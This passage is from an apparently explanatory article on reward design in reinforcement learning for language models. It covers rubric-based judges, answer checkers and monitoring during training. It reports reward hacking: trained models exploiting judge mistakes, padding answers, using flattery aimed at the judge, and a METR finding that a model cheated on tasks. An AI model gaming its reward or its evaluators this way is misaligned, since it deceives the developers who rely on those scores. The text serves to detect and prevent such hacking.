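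There are several reasons to be cautious about the gain. Zhao and colleagues trained each version once, and only 26 validation tasks involved sound and transitions. The process and outcome judges on those tasks are different Gemini models, so they may share some preferences. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to find the right time again. The model trained with the decaying weight still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model.

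The decay could work because the trainer normalized the process scores before multiplying them by $\lambda$. Otherwise, $\lambda$ could have cancelled out in groups with equal outcomes.

### Exploiting a judge's criteria

For answers with no gold object, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum dose". A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is a form of partial credit in which the model's judgments replace the leaf comparison.

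*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the results but played no part in training.

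At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly started to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end, most of the new credit the model was learning to get was wrong in the panel's judgment. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

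A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same difference. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify all 53,447 incorrect credits:

| Judge's mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that requires several things | 36.0% |
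| Treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% |

If an invoice criterion says "gives the vendor and the date", a judge that credits an answer with only the vendor makes the first mistake. Judges did this even though they were generally instructed to require every part. Splitting the criterion in two would make the partial credit explicit, as separate leaves do in a match score. But some requirements only make sense together, just as correct arguments are no use in a call to the wrong tool.

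GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these exploitable mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the three kinds in similar proportions.

Using the stronger judge also didn't fix the rubric. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

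The rubrics had a weakness similar to that of a recall-based score. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something carried only 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a more balanced rubric. They ran each configuration once, and the panel members could miss some of the same problems as the judges. Still, all three members agreed on the direction of the changes. Even with a flawed rubric, using the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones.

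*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scores all the attempts at a prompt on those that remain. It can also remove similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate would otherwise preserve the same signal. If the criteria have equal weights, a random selection of fixed size gives each answer the same expected score as the full rubric, so the target hardly changes and the benefit would have to come from how training unfolds. Random removal also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

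*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic checks where possible and shows the judge only the evidence it needs for each criterion. With this approach, a program would compare the dates and quantities in a structured output, and a judge would score only the free text. At least the program's checks would not be affected by flattery and self-praise, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the ways to exploit a rubric judge.

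### Every bound depends on the outcome check

Dominance, correctness gates and small step weights all keep step rewards from outweighing the final answer's reward, but that reward depends on a check of whether the answer is correct. If the check accepts a wrong answer, the bound keeps that answer's reward above those of responses that fail the check. A gate can then widen the gap by adding step credit to the wrong answer. PURE's training collapsed in a similar way when its checker accepted long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer.

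Even an ordinary check can make many such mistakes. The 2026 format experiment also tested a lenient check that accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it. It accepted 192 of 500 responses, and 57 of those had a wrong final answer or none. Under this check, a model could raise its reward by mentioning more numbers, and a gate would count the wrongly accepted responses as correct.

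Stricter checks have the opposite problem of rejecting correct responses. A version that looked only inside the answer tags accepted 2 wrong responses but rejected 96 correct ones, mostly because the model had left out the tags. Training with GRPO would make many of those correct responses less likely, even if the developer had carefully bounded the step rewards.

The gold answer can also be wrong or too narrow. Zhao and colleagues generated 2,352 editing tasks and had a model audit them for contradictory instructions, missing files and unfair grading. After repairs and removals, 925 remained. For one ordering task, they changed the checker to accept four different orders. A developer with thousands of invoices may need a similar audit, because a wrong date in the gold object penalizes every model that reads the date correctly.

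Evaluators face the same difficulty outside training. In June 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

### What to check during training

A developer needs at least one strict measure that isn't part of the reward, applied to documents the model hasn't trained on. For invoices, this could be the share of objects that match exactly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores had peaked, so they couldn't have known when to stop from the reward alone.

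The strict measure, including the way the model generates its answers, has to stay the same throughout, because a change of method can reverse a comparison. In the format experiment, one model was trained on a check that read the last number in each response. With random sampling, it had an accuracy of 0.325, compared with 0.265 for the untrained model. When it always chose the most probable token and another model identified its final answers, its accuracy was 0.320, compared with 0.460 for the untrained model, though this second test had only 50 questions.

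Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for rubric training when outside judges are too expensive to use often. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can help decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

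Plotting each part of the reward separately makes many exploits easier to spot. Zhao and colleagues could see the process reward rising while the outcome reward fell, which a single total might have hidden. For a match score, the developer can plot precision, recall and the share of null fields. Padding raises recall and lowers precision, while omissions do the reverse. It also helps to plot the number of steps and the share of unfinished attempts, because both changed a lot in the trailer experiment.

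Plotting these curves for held-out data also helps. Sinha and colleagues report that their table reward rose during training, but on four of the five test sets for which they report table errors, the trained model had a higher error than the untrained model. This could be because the two models differed in which of their tables were valid enough to score, but a developer would want to check before trusting the reward.

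Finally, someone should sort the invoices that failed the strict check by training reward and read the ones with the highest reward. If many of them are blank objects, the match score needs changing. If they have excellent steps but wrong quantities, the step reward is probably too large or its gate isn't working. It also helps to read a sample of the invoices that passed, because any wrong answers that the strict check accepts will be among them.
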